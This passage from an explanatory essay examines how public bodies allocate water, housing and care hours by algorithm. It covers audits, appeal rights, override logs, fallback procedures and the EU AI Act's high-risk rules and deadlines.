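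The theory suits farms better than housing. A homeless applicant can't pay a fine of four times the value of a flat, so a housing agency would have to audit far more people or rely on records. The audits could also do harm. Estornell and colleagues suggest that caseworkers might interview an applicant's associates about drinking or drug use, which would probably discourage people from being open about either. Their model assumes that an audit always finds the truth. If inspectors audit one winner in five and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest farmers they visit, an honest winner has a 1% chance of losing the $1,000 turn and paying a $4,000 fine. Farmers with poor paperwork would presumably face a higher risk.

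Fines don't help people who understate their needs, as Chantel Jones did the first time she took the housing survey in Los Angeles. An inspector who finds a food plot that a family never mentioned should be able to increase the family's claim.

### What somebody needs in order to object

Inspectors will miss mistakes that the people affected would notice at once if they could see how the program reached its result. A smallholder who got almost nothing in the second year would need five things.

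| What the person needs | What the river authority could provide |
|---|---|
| The rule in plain words | "We serve the oldest right first. Smallholders come third." |
| The data held | A plot of one hectare, growing beans, with no permit |
| The reason for the result | The river supplied 100 units, the first two groups took 90, and the smallholders shared the last 10 |
| A deadline | Two weeks to object, and an answer within five days, before the beans die |
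| Someone with power to change it | A named officer who can correct the record and release water the same day |

The last one requires some water in reserve. If the authority has already handed out all 100 units, the officer can correct an error only by taking water from somebody else. The authority could hold back 3 units until August, but if it allocated the other 97 by strict seniority, the smallholders would lose all 3. Holding back 3% of every award instead would take 1.8 units from the irrigators, 0.9 from the town and 0.3 from the smallholders.

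The officer can correct a plot size but shouldn't rewrite the sharing rule for one farmer. Objections to the rule itself should go to whoever sets it, and the authority should publish how many it receives. When an appeal reveals a faulty map, the officer should also correct the neighbours' records, even if they didn't complain.

Arkansas shows what happens when people lack most of these things. The state pays carers to help disabled people at home, and nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to a computer program, which sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the number. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

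The errors came out only after legal aid lawyers sued. The software had left out problems related to diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy. The coding error changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly for the worse. One person with too few hours could hardly have discovered either mistake alone. In 2018 a state judge ordered the agency to stop using the system because it hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it. The order helped the people whose hours had fallen, but it didn't settle how many hours they should get.

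In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled on a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. It turned out that the state had discarded most of the records it meant to build the formula on because they were incomplete or wrong. The court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate people's constitutional right to due process.

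Both cases concern money for care, which a state can increase if a court insists. A court can't increase the supply of water, so a successful claim against a river authority would usually leave another claimant with less. That is a good reason to hear the other claimants too, but it does little to justify refusing the appeal.

### What the law requires, and when

In the European Union, people already have some of these rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. If a program alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can generally ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as the decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A housing agency that offers the next flat to the highest scorer could well fall under that ruling.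 The rights belong to individual people, so an irrigators' association or a wetland's officer can't use them.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and the act's introduction mentions housing assistance as an example. The list also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

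The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines "safety component" narrowly, as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. Its introduction adds that a system meant solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists as high-risk examples an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system and a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. A system that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid isn't high-risk, nor is one that predicts imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that errors in predicting imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but excludes that system because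 the link to any harm is indirect.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that under the draft guidelines, a critical infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

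On this reading, a program that divides the example basin's water would probably not count as a safety component, because its purpose is to share water efficiently. A controller that opens floodgates is much more likely to count as one. A program that chooses which circuits to black out is harder to classify, since it protects the grid from collapse and also decides whose heating goes off. The act deals much more with supply failures than with who gets the supply.

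| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including both kinds above |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

Other high-risk systems in use before the December 2027 date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald, the duties are otherwise unchanged.

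Those duties include automatic logs and a way for people to overrule the system. The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them, but this right doesn't cover safety components in water and energy supply. If a high-risk system shut off a customer's water, she therefore couldn't use this right to ask why, though a tenant turned down by a housing program could.

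To audit whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group, an agency needs to know who belongs to that group, but data protection law restricts such records. A European Union amendment now lets those who build or use AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. The amendment's introduction gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, which could include permits to take water. Checking for bias is optional for systems that aren't high-risk.

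### Overrides, review dates and breakdowns

Suppose the gate operator gives the irrigators an extra half unit on each of 12 hot days in the second year. Each decision may be sensible, but together they take 6 units, more than half of what the smallholders were due, and nobody will notice unless the authority keeps a log.

Each log entry should state what the program recommended, what the operator did instead, who asked for the change, the reason, who gained and lost water, and when the exception ends. Ziaja found workarounds in INFORM that nobody could remember, and end dates would have dealt with them. The log should also include requests that the operator refused, so that the authority can see if the irrigators' board has its requests granted nine times out of ten and the smallholders once, even if every reason looks sound. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require organisations to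 keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a dispute over a dry summer can easily last longer.

Every weight also needs a review date and a named person responsible for it. The best time for a review is after the harvest, because farmers who have already planted can't adjust to a new rule. At each review, the authority can rerun the pre-launch tests that varied the weights, using the latest supplies and claims.

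Some events should trigger an early review. The authority could decide in advance to hold one whenever a group gets less than half its claim or the wetland gets less than 15 units. Both happened in the second year, so the authority would have reconsidered the rule before the third year, when the smallholders got nothing.

The authority could discourage stalling by whoever benefits from the old rule by announcing that the proportional rule takes over if talks fail. In the third year this would have given the irrigators 26 units instead of 60, so they would have had a strong reason to negotiate. But where a court has confirmed their right, the authority can't replace the rule by itself, though it can still publish the audit and ask the legislature to act.

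Allocation systems need a separate rule for breakdowns. If the network fails and every gate stays where it was, whoever was receiving water keeps receiving it. Farmers at the head of the canal could benefit from such a fault and might be slow to report it. If a broken gauge reads zero, a program may act as if the river were empty and cut off everyone's water.

A sensible fallback is a printed rota that someone can run by hand and that supplies households, food plots and the wetland first. The authority should specify how long the program may rely on an old reading, who can switch to the rota and who can switch back. The authority should also hold any unusually large change until a person confirms it, since a faulty program can keep running and appear to work normally. Staff need to practise with the rota once or twice a year, because after five years of watching a screen they may no longer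 know how to turn the gates.

### How much to publish

Publishing the rule can help people cheat. Once farmers know that food plots come first, some will falsely claim to have them. But in the model by Estornell and colleagues, everybody knows the scoring formula and audits deter lying. Keeping the rule secret also gives an advantage to people who learn it anyway. In Los Angeles, some case managers knew the housing score well enough to inflate it, which put clients at a disadvantage if their case managers were new or scrupulous.

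Publishing the audit rate is useful because people who don't know about the audits won't fear them. The authority should keep secret which farms it will inspect next week.

Security is a stronger argument for secrecy. Someone who knows the passwords and live commands for the gates could flood a town, and a list of homes with ventilators would be useful to a burglar. A smallholder doesn't need either to understand why she got no water, so the authority can withhold both and still publish the weights, each group's claims, the monthly deliveries and the override log with private details removed. If a group is so small that its figures would identify a family, the authority can publish them combined with another group's and let an independent auditor see the separate figures.

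Some information is useful to publish but also risky. Gate readings let farmers check each other, but a live feed also lets an attacker see whether an intrusion is working. Publishing the readings a day late would remove most of that advantage and still leave farmers time to complain before a crop fails. The authority could let an outside reviewer inspect the program's code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings. It has to secure that right when it buys the software, because a vendor has much less reason to agree once the gates depend on the software.
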